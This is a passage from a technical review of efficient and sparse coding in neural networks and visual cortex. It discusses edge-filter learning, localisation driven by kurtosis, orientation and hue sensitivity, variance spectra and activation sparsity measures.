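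For example, suppose four pixels in a ring each have a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.5 with each neighbour and a covariance of 0 with the opposite pixel. A principal component is a pattern that the covariance matrix rescales without changing its shape. The matrix doubles $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and leaves $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ as it is, so both are principal components. But it spreads the single pixel $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ to its neighbours, giving $(1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)$, so that pattern is not one. Whenever covariance depends only on distance around a ring, the matrix preserves the shape of waves that run through the whole input, but generally not the shape of localised patterns.

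Covariances also contain no information about edges. An edge occurs where many of the waves that make up an image line up, and covariances measure how strong each wave is but not how the waves are aligned. A method that finds edges therefore has to use statistics of more than two pixels at a time.

One such statistic is kurtosis. For a quantity $x$ with an average of zero, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle x^4\rangle}{\langle x^2\rangle^2}$$

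where the angle brackets denote averages. The bell-shaped Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is $\kappa - 3$. A quantity that is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise 1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of 7. Such distributions have heavy tails: most values are close to zero and a few are large. A quantity that is always either 1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible.

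On natural images, an edge filter's output has heavy tails because most patches contain no edge at the filter's exact place and angle. Sparse coding favours such outputs by penalising activity. Independent component analysis (ICA) produces similar filters by maximising the statistical independence of their outputs, which in practice means making the outputs as far from Gaussian as possible.

### How many learning rules find edges?

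Many methods besides sparse coding and ICA produce these filters, so finding them in AlexNet is not a striking coincidence. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) found that several algorithms that learn without labels could account for receptive field properties in more than one primary sensory cortex. The same algorithms also accounted for how receptive fields change when experimenters alter an animal's surroundings. These results support the general idea that the statistics of the input shape the code, but they are weak evidence for any particular algorithm.

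Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explained why the methods agree. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when its input and the receiving neuron are active together. The nonlinear version changes the weights $\mathbf{w}$ of a neuron with input $\mathbf{x}$ by

$$\Delta\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{x}\, f(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

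where the function $f$ combines the neuron's response curve with the rule for changing its connections.

Sparse coding with one neuron is a case of this rule. Sparse inference silences weak inputs and slightly reduces strong ones, so the neuron has a response curve with a threshold. Learning changes the weights in proportion to $\mathbf{x}y - \mathbf{w}y^2$, where $y$ is the activity. The second term only rescales the weights, so the shape of the filter comes from $\mathbf{x}y$, the product of input and activity. ICA also fits the rule, but its nonlinearity is in the weight update rather than the response.

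Brito and Gerstner trained single neurons on patches of natural images with ten different functions $f$, five of them from established models. Seven produced localised, oriented filters. The exceptions were the linear function and two symmetric ones. A linear function makes the neuron learn the direction of greatest variance, as PCA does. Nonlinearity alone is not enough, since reversing the sign of the seven successful functions produced random-looking patterns.

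These patches had been whitened, which removes the covariances between pixels and gives every direction the same variance. This matters because on partly whitened images, like those in the original sparse coding work, four neurons learned patterns that covered most of the patch, while 50 or 1,000 competing neurons learned localised filters. Image preparation can thus affect the filters more than the choice between sparse coding and its rivals does.

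Brito and Gerstner conclude that oriented filters do not distinguish these theories, so finding them is only weak evidence for sparse coding. A defender of sparse coding could answer that the successful functions all favour heavy-tailed outputs, and that a neuron with such outputs is sparse in one sense. This is fair, but it is weaker than the claim about a population of neurons in Olshausen and Field's model. A single neuron learned an edge filter with no competitors and no restriction on how often it was active. The theory's description of images, in which any given edge is usually absent, still holds.

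None of these experiments used labels, but a unit trained by gradient descent on a labelled task follows a similar rule. Its weights change by the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the unit's total input and on the label, so in principle it can also learn statistics beyond covariance.

### Localised filters from a classification task

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested this with a network whose units could see the whole input, so nothing in the design forced the filters to be small. The network had to distinguish two classes of artificial images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Pixels were correlated over about 2.8 pixels in the first class and about 5.6 in the second, which gave the second class larger blobs.

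To make an image, Ingrosso and Goldt drew correlated Gaussian values and passed each through an S-shaped function. A steep function pushed most values towards one of two extremes, which gave the blobs sharp edges. A network with 100 hidden units learned to classify more than 98 per cent of these images correctly. About half of the units, which detected the longer correlations, developed localised filters, while the rest developed wave-like filters that spanned the whole image.

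To measure localisation, they used the inverse participation ratio

$$\text{IPR}(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

which is 1 if a filter has a single nonzero weight and about 0.001 if it has 784 equal ones. The ratio rose during training for the localised units and stayed close to zero for the others.

Ingrosso and Goldt's most informative control replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariances. The network did only slightly worse on these blurry images, but all its filters were waves. Because the task was also the same, the localised filters must have depended on the higher-order statistics that produce sharp edges. When they removed the terms for these statistics from the learning equation in a simplified model with one neuron, the filter no longer became localised.

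Lufkin and colleagues worked out which higher-order statistics matter. Their theory assumes that distant pixels are almost independent, that shifting an input around a ring does not change its probability, and that an input is as probable as its negative. They studied one neuron that outputs its total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its target is 1 for inputs with long correlations and 0 for inputs with short ones. For large inputs and early in training, the weight $w_i$ at position $i$ changes according to

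$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{\tau}{2}\big(\varphi(a_i) - m_i - n_i\big), \qquad a_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j m_j}}$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs with long correlations gives $m$, and multiplying them by the matrix for short correlations gives $n$. In words, each weight changes by a growth term, $\varphi(a_i)$, minus a shrinkage term, $m_i + n_i$.

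Each $m_i$ is a weighted sum of the weights around position $i$, so it is large if the whole neighbourhood is strong. Dividing by the square root removes the overall size of the filter. The function $\varphi$ then converts each position's value $a$ into growth:

$$\varphi(a) = \left\langle X\,\text{erf}\left(\frac{Xa}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right\rangle$$

Here $X$ is the value of one pixel, the average is over inputs with long correlations, and erf is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The shrinkage term depends only on covariances, so if these stay fixed, the distribution of single pixel values determines whether the filter localises.

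Working out $\varphi$ for three kinds of pixel, all with a variance of 1, shows how:

| Pixel values | Excess kurtosis | Growth at $a=0.4$ | Growth at $a=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 or −1 | −2 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0 nine times out of ten, otherwise ±3.16 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

When pixels are 1 or −1, a neighbourhood of the filter that is twice as strong as another grows 2.4 times as fast, so the differences widen until a single bump remains. With Gaussian pixels, it grows exactly twice as fast, which favours no neighbourhood over another, and the filter becomes a wave. With heavy-tailed pixels, it grows only 1.2 times as fast, so stronger neighbourhoods lose their relative advantage. Lufkin and colleagues therefore predict localised filters when the excess kurtosis of the pixels is clearly negative, and no localised filters when it is clearly positive.

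Their simulations agreed with the analysis. Across two families of artificial data and 30 random starting points, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 for data with negative excess kurtosis and close to 0 for data with positive excess kurtosis. On a third kind of data, with pixels of 1 or −1, the equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden units followed the same pattern, though some of their filters did not localise when the output weights could also change.

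### Why heavy tails are not enough

Data can have very heavy tails without leading to localised filters, even though sparse coding and ICA both look for heavy-tailed outputs. Lufkin and colleagues tested this with elliptical distributions, in which inputs of equal probability lie on an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. The Gaussian distribution is one of these. Multiplying every pixel of a Gaussian image by the same random contrast gives another, which has heavy tails if the contrast is occasionally very high, but changing the contrast of a blurry image does not give it edges.

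They proved that on elliptical data, under a mild condition on the covariances, their neuron's filter becomes a wave or a constant. In one test, the filter became a wave even though the neuron's total input had infinite kurtosis. This happens because every filter's output on such data has the same distribution apart from its scale, so a localised filter's output has no higher kurtosis than a global one's.

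ICA would also have no basis for preferring particular filters on these data, so a different experiment separates the two accounts better. Lufkin and colleagues ran ICA on data with local structure and heavy-tailed pixels (excess kurtosis 7.66), and it found localised filters. Networks trained on data from the same family with an excess kurtosis of 3.28 did not. ICA can use any departure from a Gaussian, but the networks learned localised filters only when the departure was in one direction.

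The localised units in the trained networks also respond unlike a sparse code, even where their filters look similar. Ingrosso and Goldt found that as the filters localised, the excess kurtosis of the units' total input fell from around zero to negative values. The units' responses before the activation function therefore had lighter tails than a Gaussian, whereas those of an edge filter in a sparse code have heavier tails.

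### From artificial data to photographs

The theory explains why a filter might be small, but not why it has stripes. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their filters lack a preferred orientation, the most distinctive property of the filters in AlexNet and V1. They suggest that noise might produce this preference, as it does in one efficient coding model.

There is also evidence that the mechanism is weak in real photographs. According to Ingrosso and Goldt, networks whose units see the whole image do not develop localised filters when trained to classify real images, unless researchers add special penalties or prune connections. This suggests that the statistics of photographs are not enough on their own to produce such filters.

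Lufkin and colleagues used only synthetic data, so they did not test whether the pixels in photographs have the light tails their theory requires. Whether they do probably depends on preprocessing. Whitening makes each pixel value reflect its difference from its surroundings, and in photographs such differences tend to have heavy tails. Training the same classifier on raw and whitened photographs would be a good test of the theory, which predicts less localisation on the whitened ones, whereas Brito and Gerstner's neurons learned edges most easily on whitened images.

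The most plausible explanation for AlexNet's first-layer filters is that convolution kept them small and the statistics of photographs, which many learning rules detect, made them striped. This explanation doesn't require a pressure towards sparse activity. The experiments on artificial data show that classification can produce localised filters without such a pressure, but they don't show that it did so in AlexNet.

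### A narrow path from retina to cortex

The eye and the cortex encode the same scenes differently, and image statistics alone cannot explain why. The cells that send signals out of the retina have centre-surround receptive fields, meaning that light in a small disc excites them and light in the ring around it inhibits them, or the reverse. Unlike most cells in V1, they have no preferred angle. An earlier efficient coding account explained the difference with two separate penalties, one on the number of connections in the retina and one on firing rates in V1, but did not explain why the penalties should differ.

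Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, proposed that the reason is the optic nerve, which has room for relatively few fibres. They trained convolutional networks to classify small greyscale photographs into ten categories, using two layers to represent the retina and the later layers to represent the cortex. They varied the number of channels at the retina's output, where a channel is one filter applied across the whole image.

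With 32 channels, as many as in the layers around it, the retina's output layer developed mostly oriented filters. With four channels, two or one, it developed centre-surround filters, and oriented ones appeared in the next layer, where the network widened again. When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row, to represent the relay between the eye and the cortex, both had centre-surround filters. (The very first layer had no clear structure in any of these networks, so edge-like filters do not always appear at the input.)

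They also let the filters differ from place to place, which limited the number of neurons without limiting the number of filter types, and centre-surround filters still appeared. The narrow layer can explain the change from oriented to centre-surround filters, since the photographs, labels and loss stayed the same throughout. It also explains why the two kinds appear in this order.

This fits the general idea of efficient coding, that limited resources shape a code, better than it fits sparse coding. The model limited the number of neurons but did not penalise their activity, and its goal was to recognise objects rather than preserve information. When the model cortex had few layers, the retina discarded more information and extracted features that helped classification. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) also reports centre-surround filters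 without an explicit metabolic penalty, using a predictive objective on simulated one-dimensional scenes and a constraint against negative values.

Narrowing a layer also restricts the error signals the retina can learn from, because backpropagation sends them back through the same connections. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, separated the two effects by giving the error signals their own path. Centre-surround filters appeared when they kept every layer wide and restricted only the error signals, but the filters were oriented when they narrowed the retina's output and left the error signals unrestricted.

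Hanut and Kadmon's result changes the explanation for artificial networks, but not for real eyes, because, as they point out, there is no evidence of error signals travelling from the cortex back to the retina. With ordinary backpropagation, they too found that a narrow layer leads to centre-surround filters. But those filters disappeared when the error signals were unrestricted, and they should have remained if the cause were limited room for visual information.

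## Are networks most sensitive to what is common in their training data?

A network's filters show which patterns it can detect, but not how finely it distinguishes them. Efficient coding predicts that a system with limited resources will be most precise about the values it encounters most often. Human perception of angles fits this prediction. People notice smaller tilts in a nearly horizontal or vertical line than in a diagonal one, and natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical contours than diagonal ones.

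### From frequency to precision

The usual measure of precision is Fisher information, which is high where a small change in the stimulus changes the response by a lot compared with the noise. For a neuron with response curve $f(s)$ and added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it depends on the squared slope of the curve, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains:

$$I(s) = \frac{f'(s)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

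Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and a tilt of one degree changes the response by 2 near the vertical but by 1 near the diagonal. The Fisher information $I$ is then 4 near the vertical and 1 near the diagonal. The smallest change an observer can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{I}$, so it is half as large near the vertical as near the diagonal.

In the simple case of Laughlin's fly neurons, the slope of the ideal response curve at each contrast is proportional to how common that contrast is, so $\sqrt{I(s)}$ is proportional to the probability $p(s)$. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, extended this to a population in which each neuron prefers a different value. They fixed the number of neurons and the average number of spikes, then worked out how closely spaced and narrowly tuned the neurons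 should be and how strongly they should respond.

How much more precisely the population encodes common values depends on its goal. If the goal is to transmit as much information as possible, and noise is low, $\sqrt{I(s)}$ is again proportional to $p(s)$. If the goal is to minimize the average squared discrimination error, $\sqrt{I(s)}$ is proportional to $p(s)^{1/4}$. For an angle that is four times as common as another, the smallest detectable change is a quarter as large under the first goal and about 70 per cent as large under the second.

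### Orientation and hue in trained networks

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, looked for this pattern in networks that had learned to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in a thousand categories. They examined VGG16 and ResNet18, which are convolutional, and a vision transformer, which works largely without convolution. They showed each network striped Gabor patches and measured how much the activities $y_i$ in a layer changed when the angle $\theta$ changed slightly:

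$$D(\theta) = \sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\theta}\right)^2$$

This is the Fisher information the layer would have if every unit had Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. (The real units have no noise when the network is tested.)

All three networks were most sensitive to changes near horizontal and vertical, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. Untrained copies did not show the pattern, and shuffling the trained weights destroyed it.

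Benjamin and colleagues then retrained convolutional networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. If image statistics were the only cause, the peaks in sensitivity should also have moved by 45 degrees. The networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals, but they kept part of their old preference. Benjamin and colleagues traced such a preference to pooling over overlapping regions, which some architectures use, including AlexNet. Pooling merges the activity of neighbouring positions, and these positions form a rectangular grid, which favours horizontal and vertical orientations. This effect had not appeared in the untrained networks, so retraining on rotated photographs was the more informative control.

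Hue is a cleaner test because a rectangular grid should not favour any particular colour. ResNet18 was more sensitive to changes in hue around the hues that occur more often in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel, the sensitivity shifted correspondingly, which is good evidence that the statistics of the training data shaped the code. However, this evidence comes from one trained network per condition and compares the shapes of curves rather than exponents. It therefore supports the general claim that common values get more precision, but does not distinguish between Ganguli and Simoncelli's two goals.

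*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) made a closer comparison by measuring $\sqrt{I}$ in an encoder trained as part of a generative adversarial model. The curve peaked at horizontal and vertical and closely matched the distribution of angles in the training data, which had the same peaks. Repeating the experiment with training data that peaks at the diagonals would show how much of the match comes from the data.

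An older test used correlations between units instead of sensitivity. Weichwald, Fomina and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Coding in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reasoned that a code adapted to its training data should become more redundant when the data change. They gave a trained VGG16 network 5,000 photographs in the same class proportions as its training set, then repeated this with 1,000 random sets of class proportions. Correlations weakened for more pairs of units than they strengthened in only 33 of the 1,000 cases in layer 14 and only 7 in layer 15.

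Weichwald and colleagues took this as a sign of optimal coding but did not report the same test on an untrained network. Random proportions concentrate the sample on fewer classes, and this narrower mix of photographs could raise correlations in almost any network.

### Why gradient descent favours strong features

Efficient coding attributes uneven precision to limited resources, such as neurons or energy, or to noise. Neither limit obviously applies to the networks that Benjamin and colleagues studied, which are noiseless at test time and have more units in their inner layers than the image has pixels. Networks of this kind can also memorise millions of examples of random noise. Benjamin and colleagues propose instead that precision is uneven because gradient descent learns some features faster than others, and training stops before the slower ones have caught up.

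The simplest example is a network with one layer and no nonlinearity that learns to reproduce its input. We can describe each input by its principal components, and let $w_i$ be the factor by which the network multiplies component $i$. Perfect reproduction requires $w_i = 1$ for every component, and nothing in the design prevents it. If component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, its average squared error is $\lambda_i(1-w_i)^2$. With a suitable unit of time, gradient descent from a starting weight of zero gives

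$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \lambda_i(1-w_i), \qquad w_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

For components with variances of 1 and 0.1, the weights at $t = 2$ are 0.86 and 0.18. The network's sensitivity to a component is the square of its weight, so the sensitivities are 0.75 and 0.03. At $t = 20$ the weights are 1.00 and 0.86, and by $t = 60$ both are practically 1. The network is much more sensitive to the higher-variance component early in training, but this difference eventually disappears.

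Benjamin and colleagues describe the learning rate in their main text as proportional to a component's standard deviation, but in the derivation in their Methods, $\lambda_i$ comes from the covariance matrix of the inputs, which makes it a variance. The network learns components in the same order either way, but the differences in speed are larger if the rate is proportional to variance. A component with a tenth of another's variance has about a third of its standard deviation, so the network learns it about a tenth as fast rather than a third as fast.

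Variance is also not quite the same as frequency. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and otherwise absent, its variance is $p(1-p)$. For rare features this is close to $p$, so the more common of two rare features is also the more variable. But a feature present in 99 per cent of images has the same variance as one present in 1 per cent, and a feature that is always present has none. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this suits efficient coding, since reporting something almost certain gains little.

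Extra layers make the preference sharper. With two layers, the combined weight grows at the rate $2\lambda_i w_i(1-w_i)$, which is slow while the weight is small. Starting from 0.01, the weights for variances of 1 and 0.1 are 0.97 and 0.02 at $t = 4$. At the same time, the one-layer network's weights are 0.98 and 0.33.

In natural photographs, the components with the largest variance are coarse patterns, so a linear network learns these first and fine detail later. Benjamin and colleagues compared this pattern of learning with human vision. In their model, the threshold for detecting a change in the fineness of stripes rose linearly with fineness above a certain point, as it does in adults. The finest stripes the model could detect also improved at a steady rate during training, as they do in infants and children. Many kinds of gradual learning could produce such linear trends, so the resemblance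 is weaker evidence than the experiments on hue.

When a network learns from labels, each feature has its own target weight, which depends on how the labels relate to it. If two features have the same target, the network learns the more variable one first. But a larger target can make the network more sensitive to a less variable feature. Suppose the target is 1 for the component with variance 1, and 6 for the component with variance 0.1. At $t = 2$ the one-layer network has weights of 0.86 and 1.09, so it is already more sensitive to the less variable component. A component unrelated to the labels has a target of zero, so the network does not learn it, however much it varies.

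Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle, to separate the effects of frequency and usefulness. When some angles were up to three times as common as others, the network became more sensitive to the common ones. When all angles were equally common but some had noisier labels, it became more sensitive to those with more reliable labels. The network was still more sensitive to common angles when their labels were made just noisy enough that the training set contained the same total information about every angle.

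These results weaken efficient coding's claim about what causes this sensitivity. A network can become more sensitive to common features without noise, a shortage of neurons or a penalty on activity, so the sensitivity alone is not evidence for any of these pressures in a network or an animal. It does not rule them out either, since they would produce a similar pattern. A defender of efficient coding could reasonably reply that training time is also a limited resource, but this changes the theory from one about the best code a system can hold to one about what it has had time to learn.

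It is also uncertain whether unfinished learning explains the pattern in the large image networks. Benjamin and colleagues call their linear analysis highly simplified and list other possible causes, including dropout, which only VGG16 used, and the randomness of training on small batches. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can also favour strong components. In the one-layer example, a decay of strength 0.1 would hold the weights at 0.91 and 0.50 however long training lasted. But at the strength of 0.0001 that Benjamin and colleagues used when they retrained their networks, both weights would end up within 0.1 per cent of 1.

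A direct test would be to train an image network for much longer and see whether its sensitivity evens out. A lasting preference would not prove a shortage, because a network can learn one feature more slowly once its other features are good enough for the task.

### When an efficient code should do the opposite

*Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) showed that efficient coding can favour either stronger or weaker features, depending on where noise enters the system. In the paper's model, each of several channels receives a noisy signal, multiplies both the signal and its noise by a gain, and adds more noise at the output. The gains are chosen to transmit the most information within a limit on total output power.

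If nearly all the noise is at the output, the best code whitens the signals, giving every channel the same output variance. A signal with a variance of 16 then gets a quarter of the gain of a signal with a variance of 1. Amplifying a weak signal lifts it above the output noise, while amplifying a strong one uses power that would be more useful in other channels. Hermundstad and colleagues connect this case with the retina, whose signals must pass through the optic nerve. Coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones in natural scenes, and the retina is more sensitive to the fine ones over the range of detail it captures well.

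Amplifying a noisy input does not help, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal. A weak signal in such an input carries little information however much it is amplified, so the best code devotes its resources to stronger, more variable signals. Hermundstad and colleagues call this the sampling-limited regime. They argue that it applies to the visual cortex, because the cortex has to estimate complex properties such as texture from small patches of a scene, which makes the estimates unreliable.

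Both effects can occur in one system. Suppose three signals have variances of 0.1, 1 and 100, the input noise and the output noise each have a variance of 1, and the combined variance of the amplified signals and input noise is limited to about 71. The best gains in the model are then about 1.4, 2.1 and 0.8. The gain rises with variance while the signal is weak compared with the input noise, and falls once the signal is much stronger than that noise.

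Hermundstad and colleagues tested the sampling-limited prediction on people. They took photographs of the Botswanan savannah, whitened them, turned every pixel black or white and measured correlations within squares of two by two pixels. Correlations between horizontal or vertical neighbours varied most from patch to patch, followed by those between diagonal neighbours, among all four pixels, and among groups of three. Four observers then tried to find patches of artificial texture that contained one kind of correlation or a chosen pair of kinds. The observers' sensitivities followed the same order and, after fitting a single scale factor, closely matched the correlations' standard deviations across the photographic patches.

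This is a strong result, because the photographs and the artificial textures had little else in common and the same scale factor had to work for every correlation. The match was not perfect, since correlations among four pixels in photographs reach more extreme positive values than negative ones, whereas the observers were about equally sensitive to both.

So either lower or higher sensitivity to strong features can be efficient. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* explains that features that vary a lot should be hard to detect if samples are plentiful, but easy to detect if sampling noise is the main limit. Neither version makes a clear prediction for a network with no noise, which is another reason to look to the training process for an explanation.

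### Networks built to code efficiently

Researchers have also built each version of the principle into the training of networks. Barlow Twins, a method that Jure Zbontar and colleagues introduced in 2021 and named after Horace Barlow, is close to whitening. The network receives two distorted versions of each photograph, for example two different crops. Over a batch of photographs, let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between output $i$ for one version and output $j$ for the other. The loss is

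$$L = \sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2 + \mu\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

where $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is small if each output stays the same when the photograph is distorted, and the second is small if different outputs are uncorrelated. If two outputs both signalled grass, for example, their correlation would raise the loss.

The loss directly rewards uncorrelated outputs, so it is more informative that the network, trained without labels, also learned features useful for recognising objects. Reducing redundancy can therefore help produce useful features.

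In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network with the opposite preference, for features that vary a lot, and cited the sampling-limited regime as one reason. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters called wavelets, eight of which detect edges at different angles. It then discards the sign of the edge responses and combines the results using learned weights, which are the strongest principal components of the layer's own activity over a set of photographs. The layers learn one at a time, in order, without labels or backpropagation.

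PCA on raw pixels misses edges, but this network's fixed filters detect them. Because the network discards the sign of the filters' responses, covariances in the next layer also reflect more complex statistics of the pixels. The early layers came to respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

Passi and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the late features. They took the photographs that activated a channel in the last layer most strongly and those that activated it least. Participants saw 24 photographs from one end of the range and chose which of two further groups matched them. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

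| Network | Photographs used in training | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 1,000,000 | 96% |
| PCA in every layer | 10,000 | 87% |
| Untrained | 0 | 68% |
| PCA in the last layer only | not stated | 60% |

An untrained network of this design already has features that people can partly recognise, so only the 19 points above its score are due to learning. PCA on top of random layers did no better than random layers alone, so the benefit depends on repeating the procedure through the network. People also responded faster to features with higher variance, though the correlation was modest (0.37).

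Passi and colleagues then used the networks to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. After training on only 1,000 photographs, the PCA network predicted activity in the higher visual areas much better than an untrained one. Adding training with labels further improved the predictions from its later layers, and this combination was clearly better than training with labels alone. With 10,000 photographs, the two performed about equally well.

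The PCA stage also helped networks learn to classify objects from few examples. This advantage disappeared when Passi and colleagues shuffled the PCA weights, so it came from the learned patterns. But PCA alone did not produce strong classification or the best brain predictions, and they conclude that supervision is still necessary.

This is a more ambitious success for efficient coding than edge filters in a first layer, because the same simple rule produced recognisable features through 11 layers. However, the rule started with edge detectors already in place. The result also does not establish whether ordinary training follows a similar course, though Passi and colleagues point to a link with Benjamin's linear networks, in which gradient descent also learns strong components first.

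### How a code spreads its variance

The preference for strong features also shows in how the activity of a layer or brain area is distributed among its principal components. The variances of these components, sorted from largest to smallest, form a variance spectrum. The spectrum is flat for a perfectly whitened code and steep for one with most of its variance in a few dimensions. Many measured spectra roughly follow a power law, in which component $n$ has a variance proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With 1,000 components, the ten strongest account for 1 per cent of the variance if $\alpha = 0$, 8 per cent if $\alpha = 0.5$ and 39 per cent if $\alpha = 1$.

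In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues measured this in the visual cortex of mice, recording about 10,000 neurons while the mice saw 2,800 photographs. They showed each photograph at least twice and kept only the variation that repeated, which *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes as a good estimate of the variance due to the stimulus. The exponent was close to 1.

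Stringer and colleagues also offered a theory of why the exponent might be close to 1. Later components tend to carry finer details of the image, and if they have too much variance, a tiny change in the image can change the response greatly. For a very large population to respond smoothly to images that vary along $d$ dimensions, the spectrum has to fall faster than $n^{-(1+2/d)}$. The exponent in this limit is 1.25 for $d = 8$ and approaches 1 as $d$ grows. An exponent close to 1 would therefore make the code about as detailed as it can be while staying smooth. *The fractal brain* places such a code between an efficient code without redundancy and a robust code with some.

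Artificial networks are well suited to testing this because they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network choose the wrong label. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) added a penalty to the loss that pushed a layer's spectrum towards an exponent of 1. On images of handwritten digits, this made a network with one hidden layer significantly more robust to two standard attacks, even though it was not trained on adversarial examples.

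In deeper networks, the middle layers also affected robustness, which a theory about only the final representation does not predict. When Nassar and colleagues whitened the second of three hidden layers, the network became very fragile. Pushing the last hidden layer's exponent to 1 did not fix this in a fully connected network, though it helped in a convolutional one. These experiments show that the spectrum can affect robustness in small networks, but not whether ordinary training produces such a spectrum, since the penalty imposed it.

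Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared 166 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques with two common image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The exponent of the eigenspectrum was close to 1 in the neurons, as in mice, but much lower in both networks. Versions of the networks trained to resist adversarial examples predicted the macaque neurons better and had slightly higher exponents, though still well below 1. Adversarial training changes many things about a network, so we cannot conclude from this comparison that the spectrum made the networks more robust.

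Kong and colleagues also found that many units in these networks preferred very fine patterns, whereas relatively few cells in the macaque visual cortex do. This seems at odds with the linear model, in which the network learns coarse patterns first and is still less sensitive to fine ones when training stops. Fine detail may be useful enough for labelling photographs to outweigh its low variance. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the number of units that prefer a pattern is a different measure from a layer's total sensitivity to it.

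More recent work suggests that a single exponent doesn't describe the spectrum well enough. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) reports that the spectra of networks trained with ordinary backpropagation follow two power laws, one for the stronger components and another for the weaker. The second part of the spectrum falls more slowly than in networks trained layer by layer with a method designed to improve the geometry of their representations, and the paper attributes the ordinary networks' weak robustness to this slower fall. It also cites recent evidence that the spectrum in the mouse visual cortex has two parts. If that holds, a network could have the same average exponent as a brain area but divide its variance between coarse and fine features differently than the brain area does.

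## Are the activations of trained networks sparse?

A layer has population sparseness if each input activates only a few of its units, and lifetime sparseness if each unit responds to only a few inputs. Suppose one unit in a layer of ten responds to every input and the other nine are dead, meaning that they never respond. Each input then activates 10 per cent of the units, so population sparseness is high, but the one working unit has no lifetime sparseness. If each unit instead responded to a different tenth of the inputs, the layer would be sparse in both senses. On average, 10 per cent of the units are active in both cases, so measuring this average alone is not enough to tell a sparse code from a small network with many dead units.

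Neuroscientists often use the Treves–Rolls ratio, which also takes the strength of activity into account. For $N$ units with activities $r_i$ it is

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

If one out of ten units has an activity of 1 and the rest have 0, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.1, which is 0.1. If all ten are equally active, the ratio is 1. If one has an activity of 1 and the others have 0.1, it is about 0.33, even though every unit is active. Averaging over inputs for one unit, instead of over units for one input, gives lifetime sparseness. The formula assumes that activity is never negative. If half the units were at 1 and half at −1, the ratio would be 0, as if the layer were extremely sparse.

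### Why counting zeros is not enough

The simplest measure of sparsity is the share of units whose activity is exactly zero, but this depends on the activation function. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative inputs into zero and so produces many exact zeros. Most current language models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turns −2 into −0.24 and −5 into −0.03, and almost never gives an exact zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports no sparsity in a language model with SiLU, but 80 per cent zeros after fine-tuning with ReLU, though the ReLU model performed worse.

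The same paper examined a model with ReLU and found that many units had incoming weights very close to zero. Such units contribute almost nothing for any input, so their zeros reduce the network's effective size without making its code sparser.

Many language models also use gated layers, in which each unit computes two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g)\times u$$

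According to *Prox* (2026), this is the most widely adopted gated design, used in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. The product is close to zero if either factor is, and it can be negative, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a unit counts as inactive.

### Image networks

In *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020) measured population sparseness in AlexNet and VGG11, a similar but deeper network. They used 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and averaged each unit's activity over the photographs in a category. Their index is very close to $1-a$ in a large layer, so higher values mean a sparser code. The median index was below 0.4 in every layer, and no category scored above 0.6.

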